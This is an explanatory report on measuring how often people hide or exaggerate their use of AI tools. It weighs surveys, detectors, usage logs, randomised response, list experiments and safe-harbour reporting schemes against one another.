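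All these surveys miss people who also hide their AI use from the survey. Suppose that 60 of a company's employees use AI and 30 of them hide it from their managers. If 20 of the 30 admit this in a survey and the other 10 say they don't use AI, the survey will record 50 users, of whom 40% hide it, when the true figure is 50%. If the company frightens its staff and only 5 of the 30 admit it, the survey will record 35 users, of whom 14% hide it. The measured rate of hiding can therefore fall because people have become more afraid, even if just as many hide their use.

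In the Deloitte survey, 63% of respondents worried that their manager might think AI could do their job, which gave them a reason to hide their AI use. Almost 10% admitted using a forbidden or disapproved tool, and if none of those admissions were false, the true share is at least that high. The survey gives no useful maximum, because some people who admitted using AI may have lied about which tools they used.

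### Disclosure in research papers

Research papers allow a different comparison because outsiders can read both the text and the disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them let researchers use AI if they disclosed it, and 27 prohibited it. Nearly all the rest had no identifiable policy.

He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the researchers had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

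To estimate actual use, researchers compared the adjectives in millions of abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing. Suppose "pivotal" makes up 1 in 1,000 adjectives in human writing and 11 in 1,000 in AI writing. If it makes up 2.7 in 1,000 in a large group of abstracts, a mixture of 17% AI and 83% human writing would explain the figure. The actual method finds the mixture that best fits all the adjectives together.

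He and Bu divided their estimate for early 2025 by the disclosure rate and got a ratio of about 40 to 1, which implies an AI share of about 17%. They interpret this as 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use for every paper that disclosed it. The candour rate, as defined in the previous section, would be 2.5%.

However, the disclosure rate is a share of papers, while the 17% is the share of AI writing across a whole group of abstracts. It would be the same whether AI had written 17% of the abstracts in full or 17% of every abstract. In the second case, every paper would have used AI, and the ratio of use to disclosure would be over 230 to 1. If AI had written half of each abstract it was used on, 34% of papers would have used it, and the ratio would be 80 to 1.

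Other problems make the ratio too high. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few collect disclosures through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see them. If the search missed half of all disclosures, a ratio of 40 to 1 would fall to 20 to 1. Some people also write in a formulaic style that the method can misclassify as AI-written, which would inflate the estimate of use.

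The 0.43% disclosure rate for early 2025 also rests on at most about 19 disclosures, because the full-text sample contains only 4,513 papers from that year. With so few, chance alone could put the true ratio anywhere between about 25 to 1 and 70 to 1, even if everything else were right. The sample also leans towards open-access journals, where He and Bu found that AI writing had grown faster. About two-thirds of the full-text papers came from journals in which more than three-quarters of articles were open access, compared with about a quarter of all the papers in the original dataset.

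None of these corrections makes it plausible that most researchers who used AI disclosed it. Even a ratio of 10 to 1 would mean that 90% did not. But the evidence is too weak to treat 40 to 1 as a measurement. Non-disclosure also did not always break the rules. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some researchers may have submitted their papers before their journal had one. Others may have thought that using AI to correct grammar didn't count.

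Journals' AI policies seem to have made little difference. Estimated AI use grew at similar rates in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of all journals had one, and those journals published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure.

Disclosure is far more common in some parts of computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference, and 64% of those submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. These figures aren't directly comparable with He and Bu's because they cover uses other than writing, such as coding, and because in some of the ICLR statements the researchers report not using AI. Still, the gap is large enough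 that a candour rate from journals in general would be a poor guide to these conferences.

Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary when AI helped design the research and humans had little involvement. The disclosure statements mostly mentioned polishing text and editing code. Researchers may use AI more for those tasks, but they may also admit the least risky uses and leave out the ones that readers care about.

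### False alarms from detectors

Unlike He and Bu's method, an AI detector can assess individual papers. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI-generated text, and the share flagged each month rose from zero to 11.3%. Although the journal had a disclosure policy, only 15 articles disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing, and the detector flagged just 6 of those.

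Some of the 189 flagged articles that did not disclose AI use may not have used it. The detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before generative AI became popular. If it wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flags are false alarms.

A flag is more likely to be correct when AI use is more common. Suppose the detector catches 40% of articles with AI use, as it did among the 15 that disclosed it, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table applies these rates to 1,000 articles.

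| Articles that used AI | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged article used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 100 (10%) | 40 | 9 | 82% |
| 260 (26%) | 104 | 7 | 93% |

In the top row, more than half the flagged researchers are innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human writing. An employer that disciplined flagged staff in an office where few people used AI would also punish mostly innocent people. In the bottom row, flags are usually right, but the detector misses 156 articles.

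The same rates can turn the share of flagged articles into an estimate of use. If u is the share of articles that used AI, t the share of those that the detector flags and f the share of other articles that it flags, the total share flagged is ut + (1 − u)f. Solving for u gives

u = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

For March 2025, this is (11.3% − 1%) / (40% − 1%), or about 26%. The estimate is more than twice the share flagged because, under these assumptions, the detector misses many more articles than it wrongly flags.

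The 40% comes from only 15 articles. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 16%, which would put AI use in March 2025 at about 69%, to about 68%, which would put it at about 15%. Wolfrath and colleagues chose not to adjust their results in this way, partly because the sample was so small and partly because they did not know how much of each article AI had written. Researchers who disclose may also use AI differently from those who hide it. And a detector may make more mistakes on people writing in a second language, so applying a single false-alarm rate can be unfair to them.

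An employer could estimate the detector's error rates more accurately by testing it on a few hundred documents that its staff wrote before generative AI was available, and a few hundred that they wrote with AI for the test. It could then estimate AI use across the company without accusing anyone.

### Self-reports and usage logs

AI companies and employers often have logs of how people use their tools. In *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 ChatGPT users with chat histories donated by 24 volunteers, but did not match any person's answers with that person's own log.

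The groups used ChatGPT a similar amount. Survey respondents reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs contained, which is the opposite of underreporting. The groups differed much more in how they used it. Survey respondents said they typically wrote paragraph-length prompts, while the logs contained many more one-line prompts. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

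People who volunteer for a study of their ChatGPT use probably have little to hide, so these gaps are more likely to come from faulty memory than from concealment. Quick questions, for example, are easy to forget. A gap between a survey and a log therefore doesn't measure dishonesty. An analyst needs to estimate how much people misreport by mistake before attributing the rest of the gap to fear, and two groups of 24 are too small for that estimate.

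People also misjudge what AI does for them, even when they have no obvious reason to lie about it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

Agarwal and colleagues also found a case in which self-reports seem to have been accurate. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed its staff anonymously, and 3% of the 412 respondents said they had used none of the AI tools the company paid for. This was consistent with the share of non-users in the rest of the company. JetBrains allowed AI use and set no target for it, so employees had little to gain by overstating or understating their use.

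### Where employers reward AI use

Employees can also have reasons to exaggerate. In a survey of 1,000 full-time American employees involving the analytics company Visier, 48% admitted exaggerating how much they used AI or how good they were at it, according to PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* (2026). In the WalkMe survey, 45% of Gen Z workers admitted pretending to be more skilled with AI than they were, compared with 13% of baby boomers. Like the figures for hiding AI use, these leave out people who wouldn't admit it.

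Exaggeration and concealment can occur in the same office and cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 employees use AI, but 15 of them deny it and 15 non-users claim to use it. A survey will still show exactly 60% use, even though 30 of the answers are wrong. An employer can use that result to decide how many licences to buy, but not who needs training.

Some companies have avoided self-reports by measuring each employee's spending on tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, and the employer's bill records how many each employee has used. Agarwal and colleagues describe several attempts to reward high spending. A Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the top user, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets.

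Employees can inflate this figure by giving an AI agent pointless work, though not just by claiming to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues mention press reports of people doing this but regard the evidence as anecdotal. Amazon has since closed a leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of its teams' use of AI. Meta has told engineers that it will not use token counts to evaluate their impact.

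Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers, who had no token targets to meet, for five weeks and compared the tokens each used with the number of commits, or saved changes to the company's code. Engineers made only about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token spending near the top of the range was 39 to 240 times spending near the bottom.

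Some of the extra spending may have paid for useful work that produced no code. In nearly nine out of ten evaluations of the coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agents for something besides coding, such as research or planning. Token spend is therefore a reasonable measure of how heavily someone uses the agents the company pays for, but a poor measure of what that person achieves.

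It also cannot show how many people use AI. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, so the count depends on how much use the company requires before it calls someone a user. When the software engineer Steve Yegge said that Google's staff had barely adopted AI, Google replied that 40,000 of them used AI agents each week. Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both sides could be right. The amount of work that a fixed threshold represents also changes with the technology. JetBrains engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks when they used a newer model.

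### Use on personal accounts

Company records leave out AI use outside the tools and accounts the company monitors. JetBrains' figures covered coding agents but not chatbots, so some of the 178 engineers with no recorded use may still have used AI. Claims Journal reports that Cyberhaven, a security company that tracks data movements at hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees used AI through personal accounts. An employment lawyer told the publication that employers may have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones.

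Monitoring could make this worse. If an employer logs AI use on its own network, employees who want to hide their use have a reason to switch to their phones, where it is no more likely to be detected than before. Gloucestershire Police, in England, dismissed a member of staff who had used personal accounts to get around blocked sites. David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that IT teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture".

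This evidence is consistent with monitoring pushing people towards personal accounts, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Cyberhaven's figure is not a comparison of use before and after an employer began monitoring, and people also use personal accounts for other reasons, including convenience and the lack of a company tool. One dismissal shows that an employee will sometimes get around a block, but not how many others stopped using AI because of the block.

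An employer could get better evidence from a measure that doesn't depend on which account people use. Suppose half of its staff appear in its AI logs, and it estimates from word frequencies that AI wrote 20% of the text in staff reports. After it announces monitoring, the share of staff in the logs falls to 35%. If those who no longer appear have stopped using AI and everyone else writes as before, the AI share of the text should fall to about 14%. If it stays at 20%, much of the missing use has probably moved to personal accounts. The comparison would be more convincing if the employer introduced monitoring in some departments before others, to rule out changes that affected everyone.

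## Designing survey questions that people can answer truthfully

Company records miss AI use on phones and personal accounts, so an employer may have to ask employees about it. Before writing any questions, the employer has to decide who will ask them, whether anyone can trace the answers to individual employees, and what it will do with the results.

### Who asks

*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) analysed 98 interviews that Verì, an employee of a software company, held with colleagues about their AI use. The interviews were live video calls lasting 10 to 30 minutes. Anyone who had broken a rule would have had to admit it face to face to a colleague working on the company's behalf. Verì acknowledges that this may have affected answers on sensitive topics, but the data can't show by how much.

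People admit more when they answer alone. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked University of Maryland graduates about matters such as failing grades and checked their answers against university records. Graduates who answered online disclosed more embarrassing facts, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to a telephone interviewer.

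An outside researcher can also provide some separation between staff and their managers, but this helps less if the invitation comes from the institution that can punish respondents. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates about cheating with ChatGPT. The students' own schools, which told them every semester that they could be expelled for cheating, sent the invitations through their internal systems.

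### Whether anyone can trace an answer

In an anonymous survey, nobody can connect an answer to a person, while in a confidential survey someone can but promises not to reveal who gave it. Many workplace surveys that employers call anonymous are really confidential, because each employee gets a personal link so the system can remind those who haven't replied.

Removing names may not keep answers anonymous. If all five members of a team say they use a banned tool, a manager who sees the team's result knows what each of them said. A manager can also work out a hidden result by subtraction if the company publishes its total and the results for every other team. An employer can prevent both by setting a minimum group size before the survey and merging smaller teams. Some teams in Verì's study had only five or seven respondents, so each answer moved the team's percentage by 14 to 20 points.

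If a survey is anonymous, the employer can't compare a person's answers with their logs, or offer training to the people who need it. Respondents may also take less care. *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) found that complete anonymity sometimes led people to admit more, but also made their reports less accurate. As a compromise, an outside organisation can hold the key that links answers to people and give the employer only totals.

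Delphino (2025), in *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, suggests that people's willingness to talk can depend heavily on anonymity. Delphino sent an anonymous survey to a class of about 120 computer science students at Georgia Tech. Of the 49 who gave valid answers, 28% admitted using AI to generate code for an assignment when the professor did not allow it. Delphino invited those students to a short voice interview, and only one took part. Some may have been too busy, but they also had to give up their anonymity by emailing the researcher to arrange the interview.

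### What the asker promises

Staff need to know what could happen to them as a result of the survey, and "We value your honesty" doesn't tell them. A useful promise covers who will see individual answers, what decision the results will inform and what the employer will not do with them. For example, the employer could write, "An outside firm will hold the answers. We will use the totals to choose which AI tools to buy, and we will not try to identify or discipline anyone."

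The employer then has to keep to what it told employees. Verì's colleagues agreed to an internal study, and the decision to publish it came after the interviews. The company authorised publication, and the published study didn't name them. This may not have harmed anyone, but employees who learn that one survey was shared more widely than they expected have a reason to be guarded in the next.

Singer, Hippler and Schwarz (1992), in *Confidentiality Assurances in Surveys*, found that elaborate assurances of confidentiality could make people less willing to take part, apparently because the assurances led them to expect more threatening questions. In *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of ways to reduce dishonest answers, Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) warn that some of these methods confuse respondents or make a topic seem more sensitive.

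The invitation also affects who replies. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) invited all students at Middlebury College to a survey about technology in their academic and personal lives, without singling out AI. This made it less likely that mainly students with strong feelings about AI would respond. About 23% of the student body responded.

### How to word the question

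Verì asked 65 of the 98 employees whether they knew of any company policy on AI tools and data. They could choose among three answers:

| Answer | Employees |
|---|---|
| "Yes, and follows it" | 6 |
| "Aware but unclear on details" | 18 |
| "Not aware of any policy" | 41 |

An employee who knew the policy and broke it could not answer truthfully, because the only options were to claim to follow the policy, not to know it, or not to understand it. The 59 employees who chose one of the last two options may all have been poorly informed, or some may have been hiding violations. Verì recognises this limit and draws no conclusion about compliance.

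The interviewer could have separated what the interviewee knew about the policy from what they did by asking "Does the company have a policy on AI tools?" and later "In the past month, have you used AI in a way the policy does not allow?", with "not sure" as an option for both. The interviewee would still have needed more privacy than a video call with a colleague to answer the second question truthfully.

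Verì asked employees how often they used AI, on a scale from 0 ("Rarely") to 5 ("Most working days"). The scale had no label for "never", so the results cannot show how many employees avoided AI entirely. Another 33 employees answered a version with the top label "More times / Days". Of these, 94% chose 4 or 5, compared with 55% of those who answered the first version. The wording may account for some of the difference, so Verì treats the combined figure as secondary.

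Describing an act is also safer than naming an offence. Nguyen and Goto asked students whether they had "cheated" using ChatGPT, so a student who had used it but didn't consider that cheating could honestly say no. Delphino asked students how many times, rather than whether, they had generated code with AI when the professor did not allow it, and put the question in the middle of a short survey. But he didn't compare this version with a blunter one, so his results can't show whether these choices produced more admissions.

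A list of specific tools or tasks can remind people of uses they would otherwise overlook. The main US survey of businesses asks one general question about AI, while a European survey asks about eight specific technologies. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that measured adoption was higher when the US survey added more detailed questions. The San Francisco Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* reports that surveys of workers put AI use at 35% to 40%, while the business survey put adoption at 5% to 7%. The San Francisco Fed attributes this gap mostly to measurement, so it is weak evidence that employees are widely concealing their AI use.

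### Randomised response

If people still fear being identified, a survey can hide each person's answer and recover only the total. In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) proposed letting chance decide which of two opposite statements a person responds to.

Suppose 1,000 employees each draw a card that nobody else sees. Three-quarters of the cards read "I have used an AI tool the company does not allow" and the rest read "I have not used an AI tool the company does not allow". Each employee says only whether the statement on the card is true. An employee who says "true" may have used such a tool and drawn the first statement, or may not have used one and drawn the second.

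Let u be the share of employees who have used a forbidden tool, q the share of cards with the first statement, and y the share of employees who say "true". Then

y = qu + (1 − q)(1 − u)

and solving for u gives

u = (y − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

If 400 of the 1,000 employees say "true", u is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 30%.

The cards add noise, so this method needs a larger sample. With n respondents, the variance of the estimate is

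u(1 − u)/n + q(1 − q)/(n(2q − 1)²)

The first term is the variance of an honestly answered direct question, and the second is the variance added by the cards. In this example the terms are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, so the survey would need about 4.6 times as many people to be as precise as a direct question. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3.

The protection is also incomplete. If a manager initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a given employee has used a forbidden tool, hearing that employee answer "true" should raise the estimate to 56%. If only 60% of the cards carried the first statement, the estimate would rise to just 39%, but the survey would need about 30 times as many people as a direct question would.

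Many later surveys use a simpler version. Respondents roll a die in private, say "yes" if they roll a one and "no" if they roll a six, and otherwise answer truthfully. If 30% of respondents have used a forbidden tool, the survey needs about 2.5 times as many people as a direct question would to estimate that share equally precisely.

Both versions depend on people following instructions that may feel risky. A non-user who rolls a one has to say "yes" to something they have not done. *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) found that people worried others would take such answers as admissions. As a result, the method sometimes produced estimates that were lower than those from direct questions, or even below zero. In the card example, if 100 of the people who should have said "true" said "false" instead, the estimate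 would fall from 30% to 10%.

Economist Alex Imas, who studies how students report their AI use, raises the problem in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025) that some people don't want to admit something to themselves. A chance device can protect people from punishment by others, but it does less to address this reluctance.

### List experiments

A list experiment avoids cards and dice. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees several harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them. The estimate is

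u = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If 500 employees with the short list report an average of 1.9 true statements, and 500 with the long list report an average of 2.2, then an estimated 30% have done the sensitive thing.

This protects respondents well but gives imprecise estimates, because the harmless statements add their own variation. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error in this example is about 12 percentage points. It would take roughly 19,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 1,000.

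Nguyen and Goto gave students four harmless statements, such as having received a top grade or planning to take summer courses. One group also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and another saw one about intending to. A third group saw neither and then answered direct questions about both. The list experiment's estimate of the share who had cheated was almost three times the share who admitted it directly. These students could be expelled for cheating, so widespread concealment is plausible. But "almost three times" is a rough figure, because the margin of error was about 13 points if the three groups were equal in size and their counts of true statements had a standard deviation of 1.

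The method assumes that people count honestly, and that the sensitive statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. It also assumes that few people will find that every statement applies to them, since anyone who reports the maximum reveals the sensitive behaviour. Researchers therefore combine statements that apply to many people with ones that apply to few.

### Comparing both methods with chat histories

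In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared Prolific workers' answers to direct and indirect questions with records of what the workers had done. Prolific is a platform that pays people to take part in research, where using a chatbot can spoil the results.

Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. They randomly chose 504 to answer directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment. Each of them saw two lists of harmless statements, with the sensitive statement added to one list at random. Each list gave a separate estimate, and the researchers averaged the two. The double design uses the sample more efficiently because everyone responds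 to the sensitive statement once.

The double list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7% to 18.7%. The direct question's interval was narrower, at 8.7% to 14.3%, even though the indirect method used four times as many people. The difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The workers had donated their histories for an earlier study and later supplied their Prolific records. The researchers used an AI classifier to identify messages sent during a Prolific study and assess whether ChatGPT's output had contributed to an answer. The classifier found at least one such case for 68.4% of the workers.

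That figure cannot be compared directly with the survey results, because the survey also included people who rarely or never used ChatGPT. In a follow-up with 500 of the survey's respondents, 63.4% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, and nobody else had, about 43% of the whole sample would have done so. Sehgal and colleagues did not make this rough calculation. Taken at face value, it implies that only about a quarter of the workers who had used AI on a study admitted it when asked directly, and that the list experiment detected few of the rest.

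There are several reasons not to take it at face value:

- **Selection:** the donors were experienced Prolific workers who had volunteered their data twice. They may have used AI on studies more or less often than other weekly users.
- **Opportunity:** the records covered an average of about 1,750 submissions per donor, so a worker who used ChatGPT once in three years counts the same as one who used it every day. Workers with fewer submissions had fewer chances.
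- **Memory and meaning:** a worker may forget a single use, or may not think that asking ChatGPT one question counts as help.
- **Classifier errors:** the classifier disagreed with a human annotator on 12 of 100 submissions. Each donor had an average of 31 submissions that overlapped with ChatGPT use. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of unassisted ones, someone with 30 such submissions and no real AI use would still have a 79% chance of at least one false flag.
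- **Other tools:** the histories covered only ChatGPT, while the survey asked about any AI tool. This could make the 43% too low.

The estimate depends heavily on how much use counts as using AI. Only 13.5% of the donors had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions. By the same calculation, about 9% of the survey sample had used it that much, which is less than the 11.3% who admitted any use. The direct question may therefore have worked fairly well for people who used AI regularly and badly for those who had used it once or twice.

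For most purposes, the share of submissions that involved AI matters more than the number of workers who have ever used it. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. A question about how often workers had used AI in the past month would have been more useful than one about their whole history, and easier to answer correctly.

### Asking about other people

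People who will not admit their own AI use may be willing to report other people's. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put use among their peers at about 90%.

Ling and colleagues attribute most of this gap to concealment. According to an article from the University of Chicago, they reason that respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so both questions should give the same answer on average. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that he thought the true figure was close to 90%, but acknowledged that the researchers had no record of actual use.

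The two percentages may measure different things. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the 90% as the share of respondents who believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students used AI and everyone knew this, every respondent could truthfully say the average student used it. The survey would then show 60% for respondents' own use and 100% for their peers' use, even though nobody had lied or misjudged anything. A better question would be "Out of 100 students here, how many use AI?"

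Even with that wording, the gap would combine two quantities:

peer estimate − self-report = overestimation of peers + concealment

Suppose 60% of respondents admitted use and the average guess was 90%. If true use was 60%, the whole gap would be overestimation, and if it was 90%, the whole gap would be concealment. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the survey alone.

Ling and colleagues asked 98 undergraduates to explain the gap. Many said that students were ashamed, or feared that others would think them lazy or unable to do the work. These answers show that students have a motive to conceal their AI use, but not how many students conceal it. One respondent suggested instead that a few visible users had led others to assume that most students used AI.

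*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises research from 1993 in which Princeton undergraduates, on average, believed that other students were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. Because the group can't be less comfortable than its own average, at least some students must have been wrong about the others or untruthful about themselves.

*Are they just delegating?* (Albers, Strauß and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for AI. The study asked 236 teachers and students at German universities how often they used AI for six academic tasks, and how often they thought the other group did. Both groups overestimated the other's use, with an average error of about one point on a five-point scale. Participants could earn bonuses for matching what the other group had reported, so those who expected the others to underreport had a reason to lower their guesses. But the comparison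 still relied on self-reports, so if people concealed their use, accurate guesses could have looked too high.

At Middlebury, whether students underestimate or overestimate their peers' AI use depends on who counts as a user. Students thought 65% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork. Contractor and Reyes compare this with the 82.5% who reported any academic use, and conclude that students underestimate their peers' use. But 23.5% of students used AI only a few times a semester, which hardly counts as regular use. Excluding them leaves 59%, which means students slightly overestimated their peers' regular use.

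In other surveys, asking students about their peers has revealed no more AI use than asking about their own. In *A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025), 75% of computing students said they used AI on homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers did. In Delphino's survey, 28% of students admitted forbidden AI use, but only 22% said they knew another student who had done it. Online students may see little of each other's work, so their answers about peers may not be informative.

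*Underreporting of AI use* concludes that concealment is a key cause of the gap at Chicago. It may well be, but the evidence doesn't support using the 90% figure as an estimate of true use. Peer questions are more useful for showing what people think is normal. An employer could also use them to spot a possible problem and then check it against logs or another measure.

### Paying for truthful answers

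In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, Prelec (2004) proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Respondents answer a question about themselves and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 40% of respondents say they use AI, and the geometric average of respondents' predictions of that share is 25%. Each person who said "yes" earns the logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47 points, and each person who said "no" earns the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22 points. Prelec argues that people treat their own behaviour as evidence about others. AI users will tend to think AI use is more common than non-users do, and will therefore expect others to underestimate it. Saying "yes" then gives AI users the best expected score.

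This holds only if respondents start from similar beliefs, there are many of them, and they expect the others to answer truthfully. They also have to trust a scoring rule that few will understand. Contractor and Reyes found some evidence that people generalise from their own behaviour, since groups of students that used AI more also thought it was more common. But the reward must outweigh the harm respondents expect from disclosure, and a $10 bonus will not persuade someone to risk their job. Paying individuals can also compromise their anonymity.

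In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) tried the method on psychologists, with donations to charity as the reward. With the incentive, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% without it. This suggests the incentive made respondents more candid, but there were no records to confirm it.

### Checks against known answers

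Researchers often judge an indirect method a success if it produces a higher estimate of an embarrassing behaviour than a direct question does. This is reasonable only if the method counts nobody who hasn't done it. A few studies have used better tests.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in an abortion referendum and compared the results with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure. List experiments came closer, and randomised response came closer still.

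Other studies found that randomised response made answers only slightly more truthful. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, interviewed people in Germany who had been convicted of offences. Just under 60% admitted a conviction when asked directly, and randomised response raised this by only about two percentage points. In *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (2005), Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues combined studies that checked each respondent's answers against records. On average, 38% of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 42% in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

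*Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* (Höglinger and Diekmann, 2017) tested whether the crosswise model produces false positives. The crosswise model is a form of randomised response in which people say whether their answers to two questions are the same or different. One question is sensitive, and the other has a known probability of a yes answer, such as whether their mother was born in a certain part of the year. When the sensitive question concerned a trait that almost nobody has, such as having received an organ transplant, the method still produced prevalence estimates of up to 8%.

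Confusion alone can cause this. In a list experiment, someone who picks a number at random will pick one half a point higher, on average, when the list has one more statement, so the calculation counts that person as half a user. The same is true of someone who answers at random in any of the randomised response designs described above. If 10% of respondents answer at random and nobody has used a forbidden tool, the survey will still report that 5% have.

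Random answers would distort a direct question in the same way, but fewer people misunderstand a direct question. Sehgal and colleagues reduced the risk by requiring respondents to complete a practice count correctly before starting. Researchers can also add a statement that is false for everyone, as *Hidden Topics* did when it applied list experiments to AI models. If the survey estimates that 5% of people have done something impossible, an 8% estimate for the real question deserves little confidence.

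### When to ask a plain question

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions. The typical difference was less than 10 percentage points, and on some topics close to zero. An indirect method such as a list experiment can therefore add more error through noise than it removes by reducing concealment.

The table shows how many percentage points of concealment it takes before an indirect question gives a smaller typical error than a direct one. It assumes that true use is 30%, and uses the card and list designs from the examples above. It also assumes, generously, that the indirect question eliminates concealment and confuses nobody.

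| Respondents | Randomised response is better if concealment exceeds | List experiment is better if concealment exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 5,000 | 1 point | 3 points |

In a company of 200 people where 30% use AI, a list experiment would be worthwhile only if direct questions would find less than about 16% use. Most employers will do better with a short, anonymous online survey that asks plainly about specific tools and a recent period. The JetBrains survey described earlier took this approach, and its result agreed with company records. Direct questions also let employers compare departments, which indirect methods rarely have enough respondents to do.

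Indirect questions make more sense when the sample is large, admission could cost someone their job or degree, and only the overall share matters. Even then, it is worth asking a random part of the sample directly, as Sehgal and colleagues did. If the two results are similar, the direct question will usually be enough for the next survey, provided the penalties for AI use have not changed and nothing suggests that both methods miss the same people.

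## Offering amnesty or a safe harbour: the record in other fields

Indirect questions can show roughly how many people broke a rule, but an employer who wants to know which tools those people used, or a regulator who wants to know what went wrong, needs someone to come forward with the details. Governments have used amnesties and safe harbours for decades to encourage pilots, polluters, tax evaders and price-fixing companies to do so.

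### How a pilot reports a mistake

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, after a crash investigation revealed how little safety information people in US aviation shared. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it arranged for NASA to receive the reports.

Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what happens if she reports it:

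1. She sends NASA a description of the event, on a form with a separate strip for her name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA passes it to the responsible authorities with her name still attached.
3. Otherwise, NASA contacts her if it has questions, stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes anything else that could identify her or other people in the report. It sends urgent safety information to the FAA and publishes regular summaries of what it learns.

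The FAA may still learn of the pilot's error from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she proves that she reported the error within 10 days of when she knew, or should have known, about it. The error must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows she is not competent to fly.

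In many safe harbours, a regulator has to know who reported to treat them leniently, but reporters want to stay anonymous. The stamped strip solves this problem because the pilot holds the only proof that she reported, and she needs to show it only if the FAA catches her.

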